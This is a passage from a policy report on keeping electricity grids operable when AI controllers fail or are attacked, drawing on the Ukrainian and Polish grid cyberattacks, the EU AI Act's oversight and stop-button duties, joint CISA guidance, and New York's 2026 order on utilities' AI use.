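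Conditions for the companies were fairly favorable. Sobczak and Behr report that the weather was unusually mild, with highs above 10°C in much of the country, and that hospitals kept backup generators because outages were common. SANS and E-ISAC rate the overall effect on Ukraine's power system as low. The recovery shows that manual operation can restore a local network, but it is weaker evidence that manual operation could restore a national grid on a freezing night.

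### What kept running in Poland

The Polish attacks came on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national response team, describes damage at the substations that connect at least 30 wind and solar farms to the grid. The attackers damaged the controllers that handled remote control and supervision, so the distribution companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely. The farms kept generating because they could run without those controllers.

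It is useful for any equipment that an AI coordinates to be able to run on its own controls. If the AI fails, a wind farm that can do this keeps running and the operator loses only the ability to adjust it, while one that needs a new command every few minutes stops.

The farms kept generating, but they were not necessarily safe. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, so the equipment might not have disconnected properly after a short circuit. They had enough access to interrupt generation too. CERT Polska reports that even losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time, but that conclusion depends on the size of the farms and the state of the grid that day.

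A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. A large combined heat and power plant that was also a target supplies heat to a similar number of customers. Security software there stopped the attackers' program while it was overwriting files on more than 100 computers. The automatic protection worked, but this doesn't show whether staff could have run the plant without those computers.

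A smaller plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 residents, did lose part of its control system. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attackers stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water treatment system at about 07:00 and locked the staff out of them. At about 07:30 the staff began resetting the controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs. The outage was short, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

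Maintenance was under way, so the staff mistook the attack for a contractor's error and reported it for information only. The attackers remained in the network until about 10:10, so they had more than two and a half hours in which they could have undone the repairs. An operator who replaces a misbehaving AI with a saved copy runs a similar risk if whatever corrupted the first copy, such as a false data feed, is still connected. Isolating the equipment before restoring it is safer, but takes time that a plant may not have.

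Resetting the controllers also erased their logs, and the manufacturer confirmed that nobody could recover them. The investigation took more than three months. The operators were right to prioritize restoring heat over preserving evidence, but they would not have had to choose if the controllers had sent copies of their logs to a separate computer. An accountability rule for AI should require such copies, because the quickest way to restore a system may destroy the record of what it did.

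### What an independent override needs

An override path is independent only if it avoids every system that the failure could affect. The Ukrainian crews had such a path to the breakers, since a technician at a substation can operate them without the control-room computers. Their communications were less independent. A crew that can't reach the control room may not know which breaker to close first, or whether a colleague is still working on the line. SANS and E-ISAC therefore recommend alternative communications for essential services.

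In Poland, unrelated sites shared a supposedly separate communication path. Many substations used private mobile networks as a backup link to the distribution company, and some used them as the main link. At one wind farm, the equipment for this link was also connected to the main firewall, which the attackers controlled. They used the mobile network to reach the smaller heat plant, which had no direct relationship with the farm. CERT Polska found that mobile networks that let unrelated sites connect to each other were common in Poland. A utility that plans to stop its AI over a backup link should trace every device on that link, including those belonging to other companies.

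The equipment must also have a manual mode. A breaker can have a handle, but the Polish turbine depended on its controllers, so the staff had to restore them. The fallback for such equipment is spare hardware and a tested copy of the control program, stored where attackers or a faulty AI can't change it. A home battery is similar because its power electronics can't work without software.

Somebody must have the authority to disconnect the control system and be able to do so quickly. Suppose a hijacked controller opens one substation every two minutes. An operator who disconnects it after 10 minutes loses 5 substations, but one who needs another 20 minutes to find a manager loses 15. SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing the steps for cutting off remote access. ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* lists an isolation plan among the principles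 in recent guidance for operational technology.

Disconnecting also takes away the operators' view of the grid, which is why FirstEnergy's staff decided against a restart in 2003. But their alarms had gone silent and did no further damage, whereas the Ukrainian system was opening breakers. A disconnection rule for AI should make this distinction. Operators may be right to leave a failed advisory system connected while they check its advice against other sources. If a controller is sending harmful commands, they should be able to cut it off without waiting for a diagnosis.

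Limits set beforehand can reduce the damage until then. SANS and E-ISAC suggest allowing each workstation to operate only part of the network, so that someone who takes over one can't open every breaker. The same limit would work for AI controllers. If three controllers each run a different 10 of the 30 substations and one goes wrong, the crews have to visit 10 substations instead of 30, provided the other two don't have the same fault.

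### How far ten crews can go

Staff numbers limit how quickly a company can restore power by hand, and also how long it can keep operating that way. Suppose 30 substations are out, as at Kyivoblenergo, and the company has 10 crews of two. Each visit takes 45 minutes, including 30 for the drive. The crews restore 10 substations in the first 45 minutes, 20 by 90 minutes and all 30 after 2 hours and 15 minutes. In general, the last substation comes back after

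(substations ÷ crews, rounded up) × time per visit.

After that, the crews have to return whenever a breaker needs switching. In the last column of the table, each crew is assumed to work one eight-hour shift a day.

| Crews | Time to restore all 30 substations | Later visits to each substation per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 hours 30 minutes | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2 hours 15 minutes | 3.6 |
| 15 | 1 hour 30 minutes | 5.3 |
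| 30 | 45 minutes | 10.7 |

Kyivoblenergo's three hours fall between the results for 5 and 10 crews, but SANS and E-ISAC don't give the number of crews it used, so this doesn't test the calculation. Real visits would also vary in length, and some substations can't regain power until another one upstream has it.

Ten crews, with 80 crew-hours a day between them, could make two or three changes a day at each substation, but hourly changes would take 540 crew-hours a day. Permanent staffing would be harder still. Keeping one person at a substation for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Two people at each of 30 substations would therefore require 252 staff, and the ten crews have 20.

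Borrowing crews from a neighbouring company helps only if the neighbour doesn't need them. The Ukrainian attacks hit three companies within about 30 minutes. A faulty AI model shared by several companies could also leave them short of crews at the same time, so their plans shouldn't all rely on the same contractors.

### Could people run a grid with thousands of small devices?

Manual operation worked in Ukraine partly because each substation served many customers. About 50 substations served 225,000 customers, so one visit restored an average of about 4,500 customers and 2.6 megawatts of load. Supplying that much power would take 520 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each.

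Suppose an AI coordinates 10,000 such batteries and must then be switched off. If changing one battery's settings takes a 30-minute visit, ten crews can reach 160 a day and need about nine weeks to reach them all. By then the first settings would be long out of date, since the AI may have been changing them every few minutes. Crews could still disconnect a whole local circuit at the substation, but that would cut off the homes as well as the batteries.

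People therefore can't take over the AI's job device by device, but they can decide beforehand what each device will do when it loses contact. That choice matters more as the number of devices grows. Suppose 400,000 batteries are supplying 2,000 megawatts when the AI fails, on a grid with 1,000 megawatts of reserve.

- If every battery stops at once, the grid loses twice its reserve.
- If every battery continues with its last command, the supply holds at first. But batteries with similar amounts of stored energy will run out at about the same time, and the operator can't tell them to stop earlier.
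- If each battery waits for a random time of up to 30 minutes before stopping, the grid loses about 67 megawatts a minute, and the operator has some time to start other power stations.

The third rule needs no communication, but it helps only if those power stations are available. Once the batteries have stopped, each one could follow a simple local rule, such as charging more slowly when the voltage is low. The grid would probably carry less power this way than with the AI, so operators would have to keep enough spare capacity for the change. They would also have to test the devices together to avoid the kind of simultaneous response that made the Iberian blackout worse.

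The Polish attacks were an unplanned, partial test of this kind of fallback. About 30 farms kept generating without remote control, on a day when the grid could have managed without them. The attacks didn't test what would have happened if a line had overloaded and the distribution companies had needed the farms to reduce their output. Crews could also have visited all 30 farms, whereas an AI might coordinate thousands of devices.

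ICS-CERT recommends that companies practice their plans for a control system that is working against safe operation. A utility whose AI coordinates small devices could begin by disconnecting the AI from 1% of them for a day, then from 10%, and measuring voltages and power flows each time. Some trials should cover a cold evening with high demand, because a fallback that works when demand is low may not work then.

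## The European Union's AI Act and AI in electricity supply

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires that people can oversee an AI system, disregard its output and stop it, but only if the system counts as "high-risk". Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, many of the forecasting and warning tools that grid operators use would not count as high-risk. The Act also doesn't require a utility to test whether it can operate without its AI.

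### When AI in energy supply counts as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make an AI system high-risk. One entry covers AI intended as a "safety component" in running electricity, gas, heating or water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified that a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction would endanger them. The provider, the company that develops the AI or sells it under its own name, determines the intended purpose. AI used only for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency, automation, user assistance, convenience or quality control isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

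An older passage, Recital 55 in the Act's explanatory introduction, complicates this by describing safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but are "not necessary in order for the system to function". Read literally, this would exclude an AI that the grid can't run without, which is the clearest case of a single point of failure. The test based on the consequences of failure supports including such an AI, and it should carry more weight because it is in the binding articles.

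According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary, the Commission's draft guidelines also place software in this category only if the company using it is a "critical entity" that its government has designated under the EU's Critical Entities Resilience Directive. A company that coordinates 400,000 home batteries could therefore avoid the duties if its government hasn't designated it, even though its failure could cause a power imbalance larger than the grid's reserve.

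### Where the Commission draws the line

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help desk, gives draft examples for energy.

| AI system | High-risk? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, radar or drone controls that guard an electricity site | Yes | They directly protect the infrastructure |
| Detecting anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown | Yes | The decisions concern critical functions |
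| Forecasting demand to optimise the grid | No | Separate systems handle the core safety functions |
| Forecasting grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Warning the control room of an impending outage | No | One precaution among several, and it takes no action itself |
| Detecting anomalies for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
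| Predicting maintenance needs on a gas pipeline | No | Independent safety systems keep working |
| Patrol robots in a heating plant | No | They detect problems but can't intervene |

The two kinds of anomaly detection are hard to tell apart. Both find unusual patterns in data from a running grid and leave the decision to a person. Human involvement can't separate them either, because the draft guidelines don't treat it as a reason to exclude a system, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes. A provider could probably move its product from one row to the other by rewording its description.

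A more serious weakness of the outage-warning example is that the Commission considers false warnings, which it says cause no outage, but not missing ones. In Ohio in 2003, operators assumed the grid was healthy because their alarm software was silent. Operators who rely on an AI's warnings could make the same mistake, and the Act's duties wouldn't apply to that AI if the draft reasoning stands.

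The Commission's exclusion of the imbalance forecast is also questionable. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but it considers the link to harm indirect. It published the draft in May 2026, before the Omnibus added the clause that an AI qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety. That clause doesn't contain the word "directly", so a court could take a broader view than the Commission.

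One argument for a narrow reading is that if every forecast that could affect supply were high-risk, a small improvement to a demand model might trigger the full set of duties. The Omnibus's recitals give a similar reason for clarifying the definition, which they say risked classing more systems as high-risk than the dangers justified. Another argument is that the EU's grid rules already require transmission operators to check the accuracy of their forecasts.

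The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an article from the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

### The duties, article by article

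The Act divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer, which is the organisation that uses the AI under its own authority. The Omnibus did not change Articles 12, 14, 15 or 26.

Article 12 requires the provider to build the AI so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor how the AI is working. They don't have to show what else was on the operator's screens or how much time was left to decide, though investigators would need that information after a blackout to judge whether the operator could have known better.

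**Article 14, human oversight.** The provider must design the AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the AI can and can't do, and detect anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the AI, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
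- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build these oversight measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Article 14 covers noticing a fault and being able to intervene, but it sets no minimum time for doing so. An AI could present a recommendation two minutes before the deadline, when the operator could still reject it but would have no time to check whether it was wrong. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection, because overseers in experiments often accepted wrong advice.

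Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires the AI to perform consistently and be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in its surroundings. Robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", such as backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" leaves the choice to the provider. The article doesn't require a backup to differ from the original, so a second copy of the same model could count as redundancy despite having the same errors.

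Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the AI, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must make sure that any input data under its control is relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, which is short compared with the time it takes to investigate a major blackout. The final report on the Iberian blackout of April 2025 didn't appear until 2026.

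If the deployer has reason to think that using the AI as instructed may endanger health or safety, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

The competence requirement has mattered more since July 2026, when the Omnibus weakened the general duty to train staff in AI. Companies must now support their staff's AI literacy but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. An operator using a forecasting tool that isn't high-risk has only this weaker duty under the Act, although the certification rules for transmission control rooms still apply.

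**Article 73, serious incidents.** The provider must report a serious incident to the authorities once it has established a link to the AI or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on what happened:

| Incident | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, such as serious harm to health or property | 15 days |

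It is unclear when a blackout is "irreversible". After Spain's 2025 blackout, power returned to the whole country within about 16 hours, so a similar blackout might not meet the two-day test, however much damage it did. This article doesn't require anyone to report a near miss that an operator corrects, though it may be the best evidence that the AI is unreliable.

The provider must tell the authorities before altering the AI in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. This would help prevent a loss of evidence like the one in Poland, where staff reset the controllers, which erased their logs. But the rule applies to the provider, and the people most likely to reset a system in an emergency work for the deployer.

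Energy companies may also have to report the same event under other laws. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives the example of the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, which requires companies in essential sectors to report incidents that disrupt their services. If a provider already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. This could apply to a grid operator that develops its own AI.

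Providers and deployers that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act puts no separate duty on the employee who oversees the AI. That person can still face discipline at work or prosecution under national law, so the Act doesn't remove the risk Elish described, that the nearest operator will take the blame.

### When the duties begin

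The high-risk duties for energy supply were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed whether or not the technical standards are ready.

A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but most of these standards are not finished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest. Providers may therefore have to design their oversight and stop functions before there is an agreed way to show that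 these are good enough.

AI in use before December 2027 is exempt from the high-risk rules unless its design changes significantly after that date. According to Legal 500, the exemption is assessed for each type and model, which suggests that later copies of an unchanged model could also be exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A state-owned grid company may count as a public authority in some countries but not in others.

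This exemption gives companies a reason to install AI early and then change it as little as possible. Stability has some value in a control room, but a provider might put off a safety improvement because it would count as a significant change. An AI system installed in November 2027 could run for many years without the oversight functions that the law requires of one installed a month later.

### An AI that recommends switching actions

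Suppose a transmission operator that is a designated critical entity buys an AI system that recommends which lines to connect or disconnect. A control-room engineer approves every action. The operator starts using the system in January 2028, and the vendor had not sold that model before. Whether the Act's high-risk duties apply depends mainly on the purpose for which the vendor sells the system.

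If the vendor describes the AI as a way to cut the cost of congestion, and the operator checks every recommendation with its usual N-1 simulation, the AI resembles the optimisation tools that the Commission excludes. If the vendor instead describes the same software as a way to prevent overloads and cascades, it supports decisions about grid stability and is probably high-risk.

An AI also qualifies if its failure would endanger people, however the vendor describes it. Suppose the operator bought the cost-saving version and after three years no longer has staff who can find a remedy without it. A failure is now more dangerous, although neither the software nor its description has changed. The Act has no clear procedure for reclassifying a product when its users become dependent on it.

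The operator could also take on the vendor's duties. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an AI so that it becomes high-risk counts as its new provider. This could happen to an operator that starts using the cost-saving version to manage emergencies. The Omnibus requires the original vendor to help by handing over documentation, describing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But the vendor does not have to do this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its AI into a high-risk system, so the operator should look for such a clause before signing.

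If the AI is high-risk from the start, the work divides as follows.

| | Before use | During use | After a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor (provider) | Manages risks, builds in logs and oversight functions, writes instructions, assesses its own compliance | Monitors performance; corrects, disables or withdraws a faulty AI | Investigates and reports to the authorities |
| Grid operator (deployer) | Assigns trained people with authority; informs affected workers and their representatives | Follows the instructions, monitors the AI, keeps logs, suspends use if there is a risk | Immediately informs the vendor, then the authorities |
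| Engineer (overseer) | Receives training and authority | Accepts or refuses recommendations; stops the AI if necessary | Has no separate reporting duty under the Act |

The Act lets providers assess their own energy-supply systems, so no outside body has to approve the AI before it goes on sale. This is weaker than the North American procedure for remedial action schemes, in which the reliability coordinator reviews each design before it enters service. Providers also can't always tell whether a customer is a designated critical entity. McCann FitzGerald reports that, under the draft guidelines, operators don't have to disclose this and may instead require high-risk compliance in their procurement documents.

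Suppose that on 3 March 2028 the engineer follows a recommendation to open a line, another line overloads, and a patient dies in the resulting outage. The operator must inform the vendor immediately. If both learn of the death that day and suspect that the AI contributed, the vendor must report it no later than 13 March. Authorities can ask the vendor why the AI gave that advice and ask the operator whether the engineer had enough training and authority. The Act gives them fewer grounds for action if everyone followed the instructions but the engineer had only three minutes to decide.

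### What the 2021 draft left out for electricity

Niet, van Est and Veraart (2021), in *Governing AI in Electricity Systems*, assessed the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act against five risks for system operators. They concluded that the proposal dealt well with transparency and unclear responsibilities, but only partly with human autonomy and cybersecurity. It didn't address the market risks of price manipulation and dominance by a few large platforms.

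Niet and colleagues welcomed the duty on providers to explain their AI's capabilities and limits, because grid operators often buy AI that they can't inspect. But in the final Act this duty applies only to high-risk AI. The paper doesn't examine which grid tools would be in that class, and these rules don't require a provider to explain a demand forecaster that falls outside it.

On human autonomy, they worried that operators might be unable to depart from the programmed path of AI that automatically manages home batteries and electric cars, especially if another company owned the software. They wanted guidelines to limit automation, but the Act in force still contains no such limits. Sharma and Pursiainen note that the Act permits fully automated operation but requires suitable oversight of high-risk AI, including, where relevant, built-in constraints that the AI can't override. This requirement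 answers much of the criticism for high-risk systems. A battery manager sold as an optimisation tool may be exempt, in which case the operator has an override only if its contract provides one.

A general limit on automation would also create problems, because some grid tasks happen too fast for people to handle. A better rule might require that operators be able to override the automated system when there is time, and to set its limits in advance when there isn't.

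The complaint about cybersecurity was that the draft set no measurable requirements and offered nothing specific to electricity. The final Article 15, like the draft, lists threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to mislead a model, but it still sets no numerical thresholds. Under the Omnibus, AI that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act can also count as meeting those of Article 15. A 2024 EU network code on cybersecurity for cross-border electricity flows fills part of the gap.

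The AI Act still doesn't regulate electricity markets, though energy-market law is arguably a better place for such rules. In 2024 the EU revised its wholesale energy market regulation, adding duties for companies that trade by algorithm and giving the EU energy regulators' agency powers to investigate cross-border cases. Niet and colleagues had asked for stronger legal grounds for that agency to intervene. The changes address market manipulation more than the dominance of a few AI platforms.

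### Stopping the AI and still supplying power

Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that stopping a machine is an institutional practice as well as a technical function. A stop needs a technical means, someone with the authority to use it, evidence that justifies using it, and a decision about whose knowledge counts. In his simplest example, a man became trapped on an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he later died. Everyone present had the authority to stop the escalator and a working button to do it, and the danger was far easier to see than a wrong recommendation on a control-room screen.

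Perez surveyed 40 legal and policy documents on AI from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping an AI. None fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. He finds the EU's stop-button clause too vague about who may stop an AI, when, and what a safe state is.

Article 26 of the AI Act requires the deployer to give particular people the authority to oversee the AI, and Article 73 protects some of the evidence about serious incidents. But the Act doesn't define a safe state for a grid when an AI is stopped. An AI that only advises operators can stop safely, provided they know it has stopped. However, if an AI controls batteries that are supplying 2,000 megawatts, halting them all at once could cause the blackout that the stop was meant to prevent.

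Perez also studied about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, retained 1,213, and found no stop in roughly 80% of those. In cases of physical harm where a stop had been possible but was absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity rather than legal authority. The exact shares are uncertain because two language models classified the incidents and judging whether a stop would have been possible is partly guesswork. Still, the result suggests that giving grid operators more authority wouldn't be enough.

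He proposes a second layer of safeguards for when the stop fails, and discusses redundancy and fallbacks that don't depend on AI. The Act in force doesn't require redundancy or such fallbacks. Article 15 makes redundancy an option for keeping the AI robust, not for keeping the electricity supply continuous. No article requires the deployer to show that it can supply electricity without the AI.

Several of the Act's provisions can leave an operator without its AI system. The operator must suspend the system when its use may be dangerous, the vendor may have to disable or withdraw it, and the authorities can order it withdrawn from the market. An operator that can't run the grid without the AI would then have to choose between breaking the law and cutting off customers.

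An AI can also become unavailable for reasons unrelated to the grid. Perez describes how, on 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and full access returned only on 1 July. A European control room whose assistant depended on one of those models could have lost it for up to 19 days, even though the assistant had no fault and the control room had no say in the decision.

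Other EU laws fill part of the gap, including the grid rules on backups and continuity plans for control-room tools. The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires designated companies to take measures to recover from incidents, and the EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires business-continuity measures. A regulator could use these duties to insist on a fallback that doesn't use AI. But none of these laws expressly requires one, so an operator might present a second AI from another supplier as its backup, even if both used the same weather feed or underlying model.

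A specific duty would need to define how much service the fallback must provide. Suppose an AI lets a region's lines carry 10,000 megawatts safely, while conventional methods allow only 9,000. If the law required the fallback to match the AI, the operator could never use the extra 1,000 megawatts. A more practical rule would let the operator use them if it had contracts to reduce demand by 1,000 megawatts and could do so before the lines overheated. The operator would have to prove this in regular tests with the AI switched off, including at high demand.

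## North American guidance and New York's order on utilities' AI

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries advised the owners of critical infrastructure to make sure that any process using AI can go back to conventional automation or manual operation. This advice is voluntary, but it goes further than the EU's AI Act, which doesn't require a utility to show that it can manage without its AI. In a September 2026 order, New York's utility regulator imposed a smaller but binding requirement that the state's utilities report on their use of AI twice a year.

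### The joint principles of December 2025

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart wrote the guidance *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The FBI, the US National Security Agency, and the cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom also took part.

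Their four principles are that companies should understand AI, decide whether they need it, set up governance for it, and build in oversight and failsafes. Deciding whether they need it includes asking whether an established tool would do the same job. The agencies concentrate on machine learning, large language models and AI agents. They warn that language models can invent plausible but false answers and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

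To illustrate the second principle, CISA and its partners describe a fictional company that wants an AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead and hopes to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. The company requires reliable detection and few false alarms, but the only risk it lists is that a faulty AI could lead it to replace equipment too early. It doesn't list the more dangerous error, which is that the AI misses a failing generator and staff miss it too because they have come to rely on the AI. The European Commission's outage-warning example has the same gap. None of the company's measures of success would show whether its staff could still find a failing generator without the AI.

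### Who answers for the AI

In section 3.1, on governance, the agencies call for clear policies, procedures and accountability for decisions involving AI. They want senior leaders, including the chief executive and the head of information security, to commit to this. Specialists in operational technology, IT and AI should take part, along with the cybersecurity team and any vendors needed for oversight. Everyone who develops, installs or runs the AI, from data owners to end users, should know their responsibilities, partly to avoid confusion over liability after an incident. The agencies also recommend regular audits and continuous checks of the AI's performance.

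NERC's binding standards already require grid companies to act when reliability is in danger. The governance advice could extend accountability to people involved with the AI, such as whoever approved the model or supplies its data. However, CISA and its partners don't specify in this section who may switch the AI off, or whether that person needs permission. Their list of key stakeholders includes executives, who will rarely be in the control room overnight, but not control-room operators. A utility could follow the whole section and still have no rule for who may switch the AI off when no executive is there.

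The agencies' advice on vendors is more specific. Some industrial devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection. The agencies tell buyers to demand a list of the product's software components, find out where the vendor hosts its models, and ask whether the product can run without constant access to the vendor's cloud. Vendors should disclose any sign that their AI can give improper advice. Contracts should state when AI features can be disabled and leave that control with the operator. A utility that had asked these questions would have known in advance whether the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 could affect it.

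### Oversight while the AI is running

In Section 4.1, on monitoring, CISA and its partners recommend an inventory of all AI components and of the other components that rely on them. The list of dependent components is harder to compile and more useful, because a utility can own a forecasting model without knowing how many schedules, simulations and purchases use its output.

Companies should also log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines, so that investigators can tell its commands from a person's. They should define a known good state they can restore the system to. Staff should know the conditions in which the AI fails and how often it raises false alarms or misses real problems. Because blackouts are rare on a grid, staff should also know how the number of false alarms compares with the number of real events.

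How a person oversees the AI depends on what it does. If it only makes recommendations, the company can put them through its existing procedure for approving changes. AI that directly influences control needs more caution because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. The agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the system's state to decide when a person should step in. For example, an AI that adjusts voltage might have to wait for approval whenever a separate meter differs by more than 1% from the meter the AI uses. This would interrupt the operator less often than approving every adjustment, but it would miss any error that both meters share.

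The agencies' claim that human oversight also maintains people's training, which is critical in an emergency, is doubtful. An operator who has approved 1,000 finished plans in a year has practiced judging plans but not making them, and would have to make one if the AI failed.

The agencies are more cautious about software that explains an AI's decisions. They encourage companies to explore such software but say it is an open question whether it is good enough for operational technology.

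### How to bypass or replace the AI

In the failsafe advice in section 4.2, CISA and its partners say that an AI should be able to fail without disrupting critical operations. Installing an AI creates new ways for the whole system to fail, and they want companies to add these failures to their existing safety and incident-response procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. The procedures should cover attacks on the AI as well as ordinary faults.

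Elsewhere they recommend setting thresholds for going back to a system without AI, for instance when the quality of the AI's output falls too low. The choice of threshold can determine whether the fallback is useful. Suppose a utility returns to its conventional demand forecast if the AI's average error over a week exceeds 6%. The AI is wrong by 3% on six days and by 20% on the seventh, when there is a storm. The weekly average is about 5.4%, so the AI stays in use, though the conventional forecast might have been much better during the storm. A daily average would exceed the threshold, but operators would only know this after the day ended. Comparing the forecast with actual demand every hour would give them a chance to switch during the storm.

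The agencies leave the hardest details to each company, partly because safe states differ between sectors. They don't specify how quickly the fallback must take over, what share of normal demand it must be able to serve, or how often staff should practise using it. A utility could therefore claim to have followed the advice even if nobody had tried its manual procedure for five years.

### The warning about lost skills

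CISA and its partners warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Operators who rely too heavily on it can also miss safety-critical information that it fails to detect. Staff may misread its output or lack the expertise to deal with a malfunction.

The agencies' main remedy is to train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as voltage readings, temperature or vibration sensors, or what they can see and hear, and to know what to do if its output is invalid. This fits the earlier evidence that information from outside the AI helps people judge its advice. Written procedures should cover all operations and interventions, not only those that involve AI. The agencies also suggest that operators ask for explanations of the AI's decisions, although the evidence that this helps is weaker.

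The agencies match each risk in their overview with the advice that addresses it. For dependence on AI, they refer only to the section on educating staff. That treats dependence as a gap in staff knowledge, but training can't replace spare capacity on a grid that the AI runs closer to its limits than conventional methods could.

The advice creates no obligations. A disclaimer at the end reads, "All actions taken under this document are voluntary". Still, a regulator could ask utilities which recommendations they follow, and a utility could write them into its contracts. After a blackout, investigators could point out that the utility had been warned.

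### Expectations in 2024 and what has followed

NERC took a similar position on oversight in a November 2024 white paper, which recommended that operators have the final input on actions generated by AI. Operators can't do this for equipment that acts as fast as remedial action schemes. The white paper is also only advice, unlike NERC's reliability standards.

In 2024, the US Energy Department thought autonomous control of the grid was unlikely soon. Most of what grid operators have published since is consistent with that view. ERCOT's 2025 white paper covers forecasts and recommendations, and the California grid operator's pilot deals with maintenance requests, where a mistake is easier to correct than a wrong switching command.

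Utilities are nevertheless adopting AI widely. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), 78% of US utility innovation leaders said their companies were deploying at least one AI application to manage interconnection demand, the requests from data centres and other large customers to connect to the grid. National Grid Partners is the venture-capital arm of the utility National Grid, and innovation leaders are probably more enthusiastic about AI than control-room staff. The figure also doesn't show that AI controls much of the grid, because handling connection requests has little in common with operating breakers.

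A British test in December 2025 came closer to direct control. The start-up Emerald AI worked with National Grid and the chip maker NVIDIA on software that reduces a data centre's electricity use when the grid is under strain, which the test simulated. According to National Grid Partners, an investor in Emerald AI, the software cut consumption by more than a third in under a minute and protected the most critical computing work.

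A grid operator might start to count on such a fast response. If ten data centres each use 300 megawatts and can cut their use by a third, together they offer 1,000 megawatts of relief, as much as the reserve in the earlier examples. But if all ten use the same software, one bug could remove the whole amount when the operator calls for it. The N-1 check would have to treat the ten as one component, even though the software runs on customers' premises and no utility owns it.

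### New York's order of 17 September 2026

The New York State Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to make the state's utilities file reports on AI every six months. Officials call it one of the first efforts of its kind in the United States, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. The review covers gas, water and electric utilities, according to *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026). As that headline indicates, the regulators are concerned about dependence as well as the usual privacy and security issues.

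WXXI News reports that the commission wants to know how utilities use AI and which types, such as machine learning or generative AI. Utilities already use it to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers. These uses carry very different risks. A customer-service program that invents an answer may mislead one household, while an error in an outage model could send repair crews to the wrong district during a storm.

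Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service described the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure as "a new risk category" for the commission to consider. Rory Christian, the commission's chairman, acknowledged that some uses may bring net benefits to New Yorkers. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what further regulation it needs, so the order may lead to stricter rules.

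The news coverage doesn't mention any requirement to describe overrides or fallbacks, and National Grid calls the request an inventory. Utilities have 60 days to file their first reports, or until 16 November 2026 if counted from the vote. Those filings will show how much detail the commission gets and whether utilities volunteer anything about operating without their AI.

### Connecticut's petition

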